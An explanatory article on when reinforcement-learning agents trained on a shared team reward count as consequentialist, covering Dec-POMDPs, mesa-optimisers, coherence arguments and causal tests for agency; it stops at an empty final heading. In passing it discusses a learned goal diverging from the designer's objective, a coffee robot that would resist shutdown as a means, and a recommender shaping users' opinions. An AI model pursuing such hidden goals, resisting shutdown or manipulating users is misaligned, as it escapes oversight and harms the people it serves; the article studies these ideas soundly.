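# When a learned agent optimising a shared objective counts as consequentialist

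## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is consequentialist if it chooses actions because of how it ranks the outcomes it predicts from them. A standard example is a chess program that searches possible lines of play and picks the move with the best expected result. Engineers train many other agents by trial and error on a numerical reward, often in teams whose members all receive the same reward. This training produces agents that do well by that reward, but it does not settle how any of them chooses, whether the team as a whole can be said to choose, or whether the reward is what the agents pursue.

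A game for two robots shows the difficulty. Each robot chooses Left or Right without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 10 if both go Right, 6 if both go Left and 0 if they choose differently.

| Team reward | Robot B goes Left | Robot B goes Right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A goes Left | 6 | 0 |
| Robot A goes Right | 0 | 10 |

After training on this reward, both robots always go Left. Perhaps each robot goes Left because it expects 6 from doing so and less from going Right. Or perhaps training only produced a habit, and each robot goes Left because that was rewarded in the past, without expecting anything. The pair gets 6 every time although 10 is available, so an observer might doubt that the robots are pursuing the team reward at all.

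The word "consequentialist" is better known from ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the ethical theory as the claim that "whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences". A person can accept that claim and still act mostly from habit. The decision-making sense concerns how an agent comes to act. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an agent that does X because it forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. A robot that goes Left because it forecasts 6 is consequentialist in this sense, whether or not its errand is moral. Game theorists use the word in a related sense. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) calls a player's preferences consequentialist if, given a belief about what the others will do, the player ranks strategies only by the probabilities of the consequences they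 bring about. This condition restricts the ranking but not how the player arrives at it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through repeated interaction with an environment. At each time step the agent observes something of its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and its output is often a probability for each action. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define the agent's performance as its expected return, the average discounted sum of rewards over a run:

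E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, three successive rewards of 6 give a return of 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26. The robots' game lasts one step, so its return is the payoff. The expected return is the average return over chance events in the environment and in the policy, so an agent can have a high expected return without forming any expectations itself.

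Training methods differ in what they leave inside the agent. Value-based methods keep an estimate of the return that follows each action. Q-learning, the best known of them, corrects the estimate after every trial, and in a game of one step the correction is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the estimate for action a, r is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. Suppose that robot A starts with an estimate of 0 for Left, that α is 0.5, and that both robots go Left three times. The estimate rises to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and further trials bring it close to 6. The robot then takes whichever action has the higher estimate. Policy-gradient methods skip this bookkeeping, at least in their simplest form, and adjust the policy directly so that actions followed by higher returns become more probable. A robot trained this way may hold a probability of 0.99 for Left and no figure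 for the payoff anywhere. From outside, the two robots look alike.

Another family, the model-based methods, learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to plan. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the vast majority of methods for cooperative teams are model-free, meaning they learn no such model. Designers of these teams therefore seldom build in a component that predicts what would happen next, though a network may learn to do something similar without being designed to.

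Engineers commonly fix a policy's parameters when training ends and deployment begins. The result is a frozen policy, which continues to map observations to actions, but the mapping no longer changes in response to what happens. A deployed robot may receive no reward signal at all. The reward affects its behaviour only through the parameters learned in training.

### One payoff for the whole team

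Game theorists call the robots' situation a common-payoff game. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, define it as a game in which, for every combination of actions, all players receive the same payoff. In their example, two drivers approach each other in a country with no traffic rules. Each driver gets 1 if both pick the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Neither the drivers nor the robots have conflicting interests. The drivers only have to coordinate, but for the robots one way of coordinating is worth more than the other.

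A shared objective, in the strict sense, is one reward function given to every agent. The word "cooperative" is sometimes used more broadly. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) includes a variant in which each agent has its own reward function, possibly hidden from the others, and the aim is to raise the average reward. These agents have separate objectives, even though the designer judges them as a team.

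Most real tasks take many steps, and no single agent sees everything. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's definition it consists of:

- a set of agents, a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state when the agents take a given joint action in a given state;
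- one reward function for the whole team, which depends on the state and the joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each combination of observations;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

At every step, all agents act at once, each receives its own observation, and the team receives a single reward. Suppose the robots had to cross a building before reaching their fork, each using only its own camera. Robot A might pass an obstacle that robot B never sees. A single camera image may also not show where a robot is in the building, so a robot usually does better if it remembers what it has seen and done. A local policy maps one agent's history of actions and observations to its next action. The joint policy is the set of all local policies, one per agent, and how well the team solves the problem depends on the joint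 policy.

The number of joint policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Amato counts (k^H − 1)/(k − 1) different histories that an agent with k possible observations can face over H steps, and a deterministic local policy assigns an action to each. Two robots with two actions and two possible observations each have 128 local policies over three steps, and so 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps there are more than 4 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Learning algorithms work from sampled experience rather than trying every joint policy, so training does not generally guarantee that a team has found the best one.

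The most common way to train such teams is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use information that the agents will not have later. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) lists network parameters, the other agents' policies and an estimate of the team's joint value as examples. In deployment, each agent acts only on its own history. The alternatives are a more centralised method, in which one controller reads every agent's observations and picks all the actions, and a less centralised one, in which the agents learn separately from the start.

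Many of these methods train a centralised critic, a network that estimates the value of the team's joint actions, and use its estimates to adjust the separate policies. A critic that depends on joint information cannot run on a robot that has only its own camera, so it is not used once the robots are deployed. In the two-robot game, the critic might assign a value of 6 to both robots going Left, while each deployed robot has only a strong tendency to go Left. The agents whose choices need explaining would then lack the component that came closest to forecasting the team's result.

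### Best response and equilibrium

What a robot should do depends on its partner. Suppose that robot B goes Right with probability p. If robot A goes Right, the team earns 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so the expected payoff is 10p. If robot A goes Left, the expected payoff is 6(1 − p). Right is the better choice exactly when

10p > 6(1 − p), that is, 16p > 6, that is, p > 0.375.

A best response is a choice that gives an agent its highest expected utility, given what the others do. Robot A's best response is Right when p is above 0.375 and Left when p is below it. At 0.375, both choices and any mix of them give A an expected utility of 3.75.

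A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The robots' game has three. Both robots can go Right, for 10. Both can go Left, for 6, which is an equilibrium because a robot that switches alone takes the team from 6 to 0. A pair that learns by separate adjustments can get stuck there. In the third equilibrium, each robot goes Right with probability 0.375, and the team averages 3.75. A team can therefore be in equilibrium without reaching its best result. A common-payoff game always has a joint strategy that no other joint strategy beats, and *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy* notes that this strategy is deterministic and is itself an equilibrium. In the robots' game, that strategy is for both to go Right.

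Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that a probability such as p has more than one reading. It may describe how often B goes Right, or it may describe A's uncertainty about a partner that does not randomise at all. If p is a frequency, it is 0 for the trained pair because B never goes Right, and Left is A's best response. That is a fact about the payoffs and the two policies, and it holds even if A has never estimated p or anything else. If p describes uncertainty, it is the robot's own estimate. A robot that puts p at 0.3 expects 4.2 from Left and 3 from Right, and it goes Left because it aims to maximise the team's reward. Going Left is therefore weak evidence about a robot's aims, since a robot may do so out of habit or because it aims to maximise the team's reward and thinks its partner is unlikely to go Right.

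### What "optimising a shared objective" can mean

It is natural to say that the two robots optimise the team reward, but the phrase runs together three claims that can come apart.

Saying that agents optimise a shared objective can mean that training raises the team reward. This is true of the trained pair of robots, which earns 6, because two untrained robots that choose at random earn 4 on average (10 in a quarter of trials, 6 in another quarter and nothing in the rest). It can also mean that the finished joint policy scores well. Whether 6 is a good score depends on the comparison, since it is well above chance and well below 10. The strongest claim is that an agent pursues the team reward, meaning that it is trying to bring about a high team reward. Neither the rise from 4 to 6 nor the final score establishes this. Two machines with a steering fault that drags them to the right would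 earn 10 every time with no training and no aim, and two robots that cared only about the team reward would earn 0 if each wrongly guessed which way the other would turn.

Technical writing often conflates these claims. Wong and colleagues introduce the Dec-POMDP as a setting in which all agents try to maximise the joint reward "while having different individual objectives". The formal definition that follows includes one reward function and no individual objectives. It also doesn't specify what a trained agent is trying to do, because it describes only the problem agents are trained on.

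A system's design objective is what its makers built or trained it to do well. An agent's own goal is the outcome the trained agent pursues, if there is one. The two can differ, as they do in evolution: natural selection gave ants the instincts that keep a colony running, but no ant needs to aim at the colony's success. Arbital makes a similar point about a system that learns to play the video game Pong. It may have no model of what moving the paddle will do, and may just repeat moves that won before.

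Both robots have the team reward as their design objective, but their own goals may differ from it. Suppose that throughout training a lamp stood at the end of the left-hand passage. A robot might pursue the team reward, pursue the lamp, or pursue nothing and turn Left out of habit. As long as the lamp and the partner stay where they were, all three kinds of robot behave identically and earn the same reward of 6. The lamp-seeker may even be a consequentialist. If it can predict where each passage leads, rank the results and choose accordingly, it chooses by consequences, though not the ones its designers had in mind. Arbital lists roughly these abilities as requirements for consequentialism.

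## What choosing by consequences requires

Arbital sets four conditions for the kind of choice that the lamp-seeking robot makes:

- The agent can predict, or at least guess, the outcomes of different actions or policies.
- It has a way of ordering outcomes from worse to better.
- It searches for actions that it predicts will lead to high-ranking outcomes.
- It outputs the actions it finds.

Choosing by consequences doesn't require conscious deliberation. One of Arbital's examples is throwing a ball to knock a can off a stump. The cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, predicts where the ball has to go, and the thrower may be unable to say how. An agent can also meet the conditions in one domain and fail them elsewhere. A chess program meets them only for chess moves, whereas a person can trace the consequences of a winning move to prize money, then to renting a car and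 driving to the supermarket.

### Systems that lack one condition

A cleaning robot could drive a new route every night for a month, weigh the dust it collects each time and then stick to the route that collected the most. This robot ranks outcomes, tries alternatives and acts on what it finds, but it makes no predictions, because it learns what a route yields only by driving it. It therefore also fails the search condition, which Arbital defines in terms of predicted outcomes, though it does search in the looser sense of trying things out.

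An agent can also predict outcomes well without ranking them. Suppose robot A, from the two-robot game, has a perfect simulator. It simulates both actions and finds that Left will earn 6 and Right will earn 0. The robot doesn't rank 6 above 0, so it takes the action that comes first in the alphabet, which is Left. To an observer, it would seem to be choosing the best response to a partner that always goes Left. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) describes a similar agent, which always picks the action that starts with the letter "A".

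According to Arbital, a coherent agent choosing under uncertainty needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An ordering of outcomes is not enough. Suppose robot A thinks its partner has a 0.4 chance of going Right. Going Right then gives A a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, and going Left gives it a 0.6 chance of the second best. If these outcomes have utilities of 10 and 6, going Right is worth 4 and going Left is worth 3.6, so A should go Right. If the best outcome had a utility of 7 instead, the order of the outcomes would stay the same, but going Right would be worth only 2.8 and A should go Left.

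A chess program that plays its opening moves from a stored list doesn't search while it follows the list. It may be able to forecast where any line of play leads and score the resulting position, but it doesn't look for a better move than the stored one. An agent can search without checking every option. In backward chaining, for example, it starts from a desired outcome, asks what would bring it about, and repeats the question until it reaches an action it can take now.

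A route planner on a phone predicts travel times, ranks them and searches the road network, but it does not meet the action condition because it does not drive. Oracles, which are AI systems meant only to answer questions, are similar. Arbital points out that in many proposals for using oracles, people ask for a plan and then carry it out. In that case, the person and the oracle together meet all four conditions. Even if displaying a route counts as an action, an ordinary route planner does not choose what to display by the consequences of displaying it, because it does not predict those consequences, such as whether the driver will follow the route.

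Imitators are harder to classify. Arbital argues that an AI that imitates a human who reasons about consequences must represent that reasoning internally. This is plausible for an imitator that handles situations it was never shown, but much less plausible for one that replays recorded moves.

### Pseudoconsequentialism

Some systems behave as if they chose actions for their results, but make no forecast when they act. Arbital calls them pseudoconsequentialist, and its main example is natural selection, which has no model of the world. Spiders whose genes led them to build useful webs left more descendants, and after millions of years the result resembles the work of a designer who had planned for reproduction. It is therefore a fair approximation to say that spiders weave webs because the webs will catch prey. A rat in a maze it has learned may likewise make no forecast and repeat the turns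 that led to food before, just as the Pong player repeats moves that won.

Past results can substitute for a forecast as long as the environment stays the same. If no one has altered the maze, the turns that led to food yesterday lead there today. The two differ when the environment changes. Arbital gives the example of birth control. Natural selection did not respond immediately when people began to use it, and human genes still reflect what led to reproduction in the ancestral environment.

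Psychologists use changes of this kind to tell goals from habits. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe experiments in which a previously rewarding outcome stops being rewarding, for example because the experimenter has moved the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. A rat that has learned a route may be following it from habit or because it expects to find water, so having learned the route does not by itself make the rat pseudoconsequentialist.

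The two-robot game allows the same comparison. Suppose robot B still goes Left every time, but the payoffs change so that the team loses 1 if both robots go Left and earns 6 if only robot A goes Right. A planning robot that learns of the change goes Right on the next trial. A Q-learning robot with estimates of 6 for Left and 0 for Right, and a learning rate of 0.5, lowers its estimate for Left only by going Left and losing. That estimate falls to 2.5, then 0.75, then −0.125, and the robot goes Right on the fourth trial. A frozen policy that maps every observation to Left never goes Right.

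The Q-learning robot is a borderline case. Its estimate of 6 for Left is a prediction of sorts, and it ranks its actions by comparing such estimates. But the estimate covers only how much reward will follow, not what will happen, so the robot cannot use information that the payoffs have changed to revise it. The estimate changes only after the robot goes Left and loses.

A planner that does not know about the new payoffs also goes Left, so the counterfactual test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it could learn of the change.

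Selection by past results can also produce real consequentialists. Natural selection produced humans, who forecast and plan, and Arbital raises the possibility that optimising a machine hard enough would produce a consequentialist too.

### Optimisers and goal-directed agents

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser thus depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything, because its designer did the optimising. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser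 and call the network's own goal, which guides its search, the mesa-objective.

This definition covers ranking and search but does not require prediction, because an objective can score outputs by their own features. A program that searches a dictionary for the longest word it can make from seven letters is an optimiser, but it makes no predictions. Gradient descent, the procedure that improves a network's parameters in small steps, is also an optimiser, so the definition does not distinguish it from a person planning a journey. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

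A broader account in AI safety describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning, or considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or judging plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are distant in space or time;
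- coherence, or internal unity in carrying out the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting its plans as circumstances change.

Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congestion. Arbital's entry uses "consequentialism" more broadly, to include the search for options, which this account places under planning. Scale and coherence have no counterpart among Arbital's conditions. A robot that picks the better of two actions for a single step, and considers nothing beyond it, can satisfy all four of Arbital's conditions while having very little scale.

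Supporters of the six traits object to the phrase "explicitly represented" because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, even though humans are the most familiar example of agents with goals. Critics reply that the six traits have the same problem in a less visible form. A system that judges plans by the value of their outcomes needs something to judge them by, and this seems to be an objective. One answer is that the system only has to represent the values of its choices, which is a slightly weaker requirement. Robot A could hold the values 6 for Left and 0 for Right without holding the payoff table behind them. But a researcher would still have to find those values inside the robot and show that they affect its choice.

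### What it means to represent a goal

Abel and Ho describe goals by what they do, so finding an objective written down in one place is less important. In their account, goals are representations that control rational behaviour and combine with other representations. For example, a person who wants to run a marathon without injury, and then learns that stretching prevents injuries, combines the goal with the new knowledge and adds stretching to the training routine. Abel and Ho do not present control and combination as necessary and sufficient conditions for a goal. Still, their account suggests a usable reading of "represented", on which robot A represents the goal of a high team reward to the extent that something in it turns new information about the payoffs or the partner into suitable changes of action.

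Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat can reach a large cheese by a route that passes a small blue cheese or by one that passes a small pink cheese. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. If it combines the goals and then plans, it finds a route to all three. A system that stores only the two routes cannot do this because it has no stored goals to plan from.

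Different utilities can also represent the same goal. Abel and Ho cite a classical result that the utilities representing a set of preferences are fixed only up to a change of scale and starting point. If robot A doubles its utilities of 10, 6 and 0 and adds 1, it gets 21, 13 and 1. With a 0.4 chance that its partner goes Right, going Right is now worth 9 and going Left 8.2, so it still goes Right. A researcher who searched the robot's network for the numbers 10, 6 and 0 would not find them, although the robot has the preferences they represent.

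*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) similarly treats a goal as a way of sorting experiences. Two policies are equivalent for a goal if they lead to probability distributions over experiences that the goal does not distinguish. Both robots going Left is equivalent to both going Right for a robot that only wants to match its partner, but not for one that wants a high payoff. The paper also describes when an agent can move between the outcomes a goal distinguishes through a finite number of policy changes, each below a set complexity limit. This defines flexibility more precisely, since an agent may represent a new goal correctly and still need many such changes before it acts on that goal.

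### Does every behaviour maximise something?

A well-known objection is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, so it is empty to describe an agent as pursuing outcomes. Shah gives the standard construction. Take any policy, and let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. Then define the utility of taking action a after h as

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

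The policy earns 1 at every step, and a policy that departs from it earns less. If a run can end early, an agent might gain by departing once to keep the run going. Setting U to 0 at every step after a departure removes this advantage. For the robot that always goes Left, U is 1 for Left and 0 for Right, whatever the payoffs are.

The objection then runs as follows:

1. Every behaviour maximises some utility function.
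2. Some behaviours are not aimed at anything. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy.
3. So the fact that a behaviour maximises some utility function does not show that it is aimed at anything.
4. To call an agent consequentialist is only to say that its behaviour maximises some utility function.
5. So calling an agent consequentialist tells us nothing about what it aims at.

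Shah defends the argument as far as the third step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about recorded behaviour: whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history highest. Concluding that the label "consequentialist" is empty also requires assuming that a consequentialist is just a maximiser of some utility function, and Arbital's conditions give a reason to reject that assumption.

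The prediction and search conditions clearly avoid the objection, because writing down U after watching a robot twitch does not make the robot predict anything or compare options. The ranking condition avoids it only if the agent itself must use the ordering, since anyone can invent an ordering that fits what the agent did. The action condition does not help, because the twitching robot acts too. Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguish the objective a system actively uses from its "behavioral objective", which is whatever its behaviour appears to optimise. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Shah himself expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be relatively simple.

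*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. One way to see a connection is to ask how much a utility function helps to predict behaviour. U doesn't help, because writing it down requires knowing every action in advance, but the team payoff predicts what a planning robot will do for any estimate of its partner and any payoff table. It is trivial that some utility function fits a robot's behaviour, but it is a substantial fact about the robot if a short one fits in many different situations.

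Definitions based on behaviour need some restriction of this kind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that one such definition is too permissive unless properly qualified, because it would count any agent as goal-directed towards anything the agent cannot influence. Robot A cannot affect tomorrow's weather, for example, so everything it does is trivially optimal for bringing about sunshine.

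The construction also relies on a very permissive kind of utility function, one that can depend on the whole history and on the action itself as well as on the state the action leads to. Simpler reward functions cannot express every preference. Abel and Ho report a theorem about rewards that ignore earlier history: in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no such reward reproduces. A small case shows why. Suppose that one robot passes two forks, reaching the same second fork whichever way it turned at the first. Its designer accepts Left–Left and Right–Right but not Left–Right or Right–Left. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for a turn at each fork. The two acceptable policies have a combined value of

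[r₁(L) + γr₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + γr₂(R)],

and the two unacceptable ones have a combined value of

[r₁(L) + γr₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + γr₂(L)].

The two sums are equal, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. The designer needs a reward that depends on the earlier turn. This result concerns sets of policies, and a simple reward can still fit a single robot that turns Left at both forks. The theorem therefore does not refute the objection, but it shows that some utility function is guaranteed to fit an agent's behaviour only if the function can take almost any form.

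### Three versions of one robot

Suppose an engineer builds robot A in three ways. The first version looks up its action in a stored table. The second uses a model of its partner, robot B, to work out the probability p that B goes Right. The third is a trained network whose workings nobody has examined. Robot B always goes Left, and so do all three versions of robot A.

| Condition | Lookup table | Planner | Unexamined network |
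|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts outcomes | No | Yes, using p | Unknown |
| Ranks outcomes | No | Yes, by team payoff | Unknown |
| Searches for options | No, it reads one entry | Yes, it compares two actions | Unknown |
| Acts on the result | It acts, but not on a search | Yes | It acts, on what is unknown |

If training filled the lookup table with actions that had earned high rewards, the robot that uses it is pseudoconsequentialist. An engineer could also fill the table by planning in advance. With whole-number payoffs from 0 to 10 for each of the four combinations, and p in steps of 0.01, a table of 1,478,741 entries would reproduce every choice the planner would make. The robot would still make no forecasts, because the engineer would have made them all beforehand. The table would have no entry for a case with a payoff of 11.

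The planner takes the action with the higher expected payoff. When p is 0.1, Left is worth 5.4 and Right is worth 1. If the planner sees robot B go Right several times and raises p to 0.5, Right is worth 5 and Left is worth 3, so it switches to Right. It meets all four conditions, though only for this game. It would meet them even if its model of robot B were badly wrong, because a consequentialist has to make predictions but they need not be accurate.

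The network might work like either of the others, or like neither. It could contain a rule such as "go Right if p is above 0.375", which matches the planner's choices at these payoffs without forecasting any payoff. It could also have learned to plan. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built in a tree search over predicted states, and suggest that a sufficiently expressive network could learn a similar algorithm on its own. Finding an accurate prediction inside the network would not be enough to show that it chooses by consequences. Shah describes a possible agent with an inner part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its actions. A researcher would also have to show that the network's choice depends on the prediction.

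## Testing a policy from its behaviour

A researcher who cannot read a network's workings can still change its surroundings and watch whether its behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

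### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it does not.

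A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese by going where it meant to, or by slipping left on an occasion when the cheese is there. The two choices are worth

right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

If an experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows of the change and wants the cheese goes left. The difference between the values is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so lowering p to 0.25 instead also reverses the choice. Making both changes leaves right as the better choice.

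An ordinary causal graph of this example has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its utility. The same graph would fit a clockwork mouse that always goes right. To distinguish the two mice, Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph, which adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable. Each mechanism variable sets how its ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule for the choice. If the decision rule changes when q changes, the graph has an arrow from q to the decision rule.

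Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. The physical law relating altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent's decision rule does respond to other mechanisms, which makes agents detectable by experiment.

The experiment works only if the mouse can learn about the change. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times, and it can adjust its rule only between trials. An intervention on a mechanism changes the cheese's usual place in every trial, so the mouse has time to adapt. An intervention on an ordinary variable moves the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse's behaviour has settled. The mouse can't learn of this move in time, so it goes right as usual. This isn't evidence that it doesn't care about cheese. The change must also be large enough to alter which direction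 is better. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves right worth 0.55 and left worth 0.45, so a mouse that wants the cheese still goes right.

### Ends, means and side effects

The mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese, though it presumably wants only the cheese. To separate what an agent values for itself from what it values as a means, Kenton and colleagues label some of the arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule is terminal if:

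- the decision rule still responds to that mechanism after the experimenter has cut the variable off from everything it affects; and
- the decision rule stops responding after the experimenter has cut the decision off from everything it affects.

To apply this to the mouse's position, the experimenter could hand out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse stands. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from p is not terminal. The arrow from q is terminal because the utility has no further effects in the model to cut, and the mouse responds to q as long as its choice affects where it ends up. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means to the cheese.

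The same kind of experiment could show whether robot A goes Left in the two-robot game to get the team reward, to reach the lamp or out of habit. The experimenter moves the lamp to the right-hand passage, leaves the payoffs unchanged and gives the robot a chance to learn of the move. A robot pursuing the lamp now goes Right, while one pursuing the reward keeps going Left. If the experimenter instead leaves the lamp in place and makes the payoff for Right higher than for Left, only the robot pursuing the reward switches. A robot acting from habit goes Left in both cases.

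*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a related test to separate intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he would get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

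Intention in this sense covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist shutdown, because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway. Terminal arrows would identify only the coffee. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a man driving to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, not knowing it is his uncle. He does not intend that death. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural definition, but it matches the belief-based one only if the agent is robustly optimal and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility.

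### What the procedure assumes

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure for discovering agents. The experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, varies one of them and checks whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair gives the arrows of the graph, and cutting variables off from their effects shows which arrows are terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism.

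The procedure provably finds the right agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Every agent must play a best response in every situation, and must break ties in a fixed order so that it never switches without a reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable, and the agents must be able to learn about it. The proof also excludes agents that share a utility, because the procedure can mistake them for a single agent. A trained network is unlikely to choose the best action in every situation, so the theorem's guarantee would not apply to a real experiment, but the experiment could still provide good evidence. If robot A follows the lamp every time the experimenter moves it, the lamp's position clearly affects what the robot does.

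### Training processes and frozen policies

The test gives different answers for a thermostat depending on whether its design process counts as part of the system. Suppose a heater starts to cool the room instead of heating it. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so on its own it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

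Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process passes the test because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but the learned policy generally fails because it is frozen after training and does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. Retraining the frozen robot on payoffs that favour Right would probably produce a robot that goes Right.

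One view is that the relevant system for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that created it, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. Including the training process makes sense when explaining why a robot has its policy. But training is no longer running after deployment, so predicting what the robot will do then requires judging the frozen policy on its own.

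Including the training process can also reveal an influence that a designer meant to exclude. One proposal is to reward a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such a model from past data on real users. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the data would change, and so would the predicted clicks and the policy the recommender learns. Because the policy depends on how recommendations change people, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender may be influencing them in a goal-directed way.

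A system can pass the test without forecasting. The Q-learning robot passes as long as it keeps learning. Natural selection would also change the webs spiders build, over many generations, if different webs began to catch more prey. Both fit the definition of agents as systems that adapt, even though natural selection is pseudoconsequentialist.

### Frozen policies that adapt within an episode

The result for frozen policies has an exception. Kenton and colleagues assume that the mouse can adapt only between episodes (separate runs of the task), but a policy with a memory can also adapt during an episode, even though its parameters are fixed.

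Suppose training gives robot A a single rule for an episode of 20 rounds: go Left once, go Right once, then repeat whichever scored more. Robot B always goes Left. With the original payoffs, the team scores 6 and then 0, so robot A goes Left for the remaining 18 rounds. Now suppose the payoffs change before the episode starts, so that the team scores −1 if both robots go Left and 6 if only robot A goes Right. The team scores −1 and then 6, so robot A goes Right for the remaining 18 rounds. Robot A's parameters are the same in both episodes.

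Whether robot A's policy has changed depends on what counts as the policy. The rule that maps whole histories to actions is the same, but from the third round onwards the robot has switched from always going Left to always going Right. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, a bandit algorithm that repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first. When they leave the first round out of the graph but keep its effect, a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism for the reward to the mechanism for the choice, and the procedure correctly identifies a decision and a utility. They do not discuss frozen networks with a memory, but the same construction fits robot A. Its rounds play the same role as the mouse's repeated trials, so robot A passes the test for its later choices.

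The robot passes the test only when its rule can handle the change. If the payoffs change in the tenth round, it does not switch, because it stopped comparing the actions after the second round. Or suppose that going Right yields 20, but only from the second consecutive time. The robot tries Right once, earns nothing and goes back to Left, whereas a planner that knew the payoffs would go Right from the start. The robot's rule contains no forecast, like the cleaning robot's, but here training supplied the rule for trying things out.

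A frozen policy can also adapt when its input includes information about the change. The planning version of robot A receives the payoffs and an estimate of its partner, so it can respond to new payoffs in the first round. The large table of choices planned in advance can do the same if it has an entry for the new payoffs. A frozen policy can therefore pass the counterfactual test whether or not it plans.

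### Measuring goal-directedness

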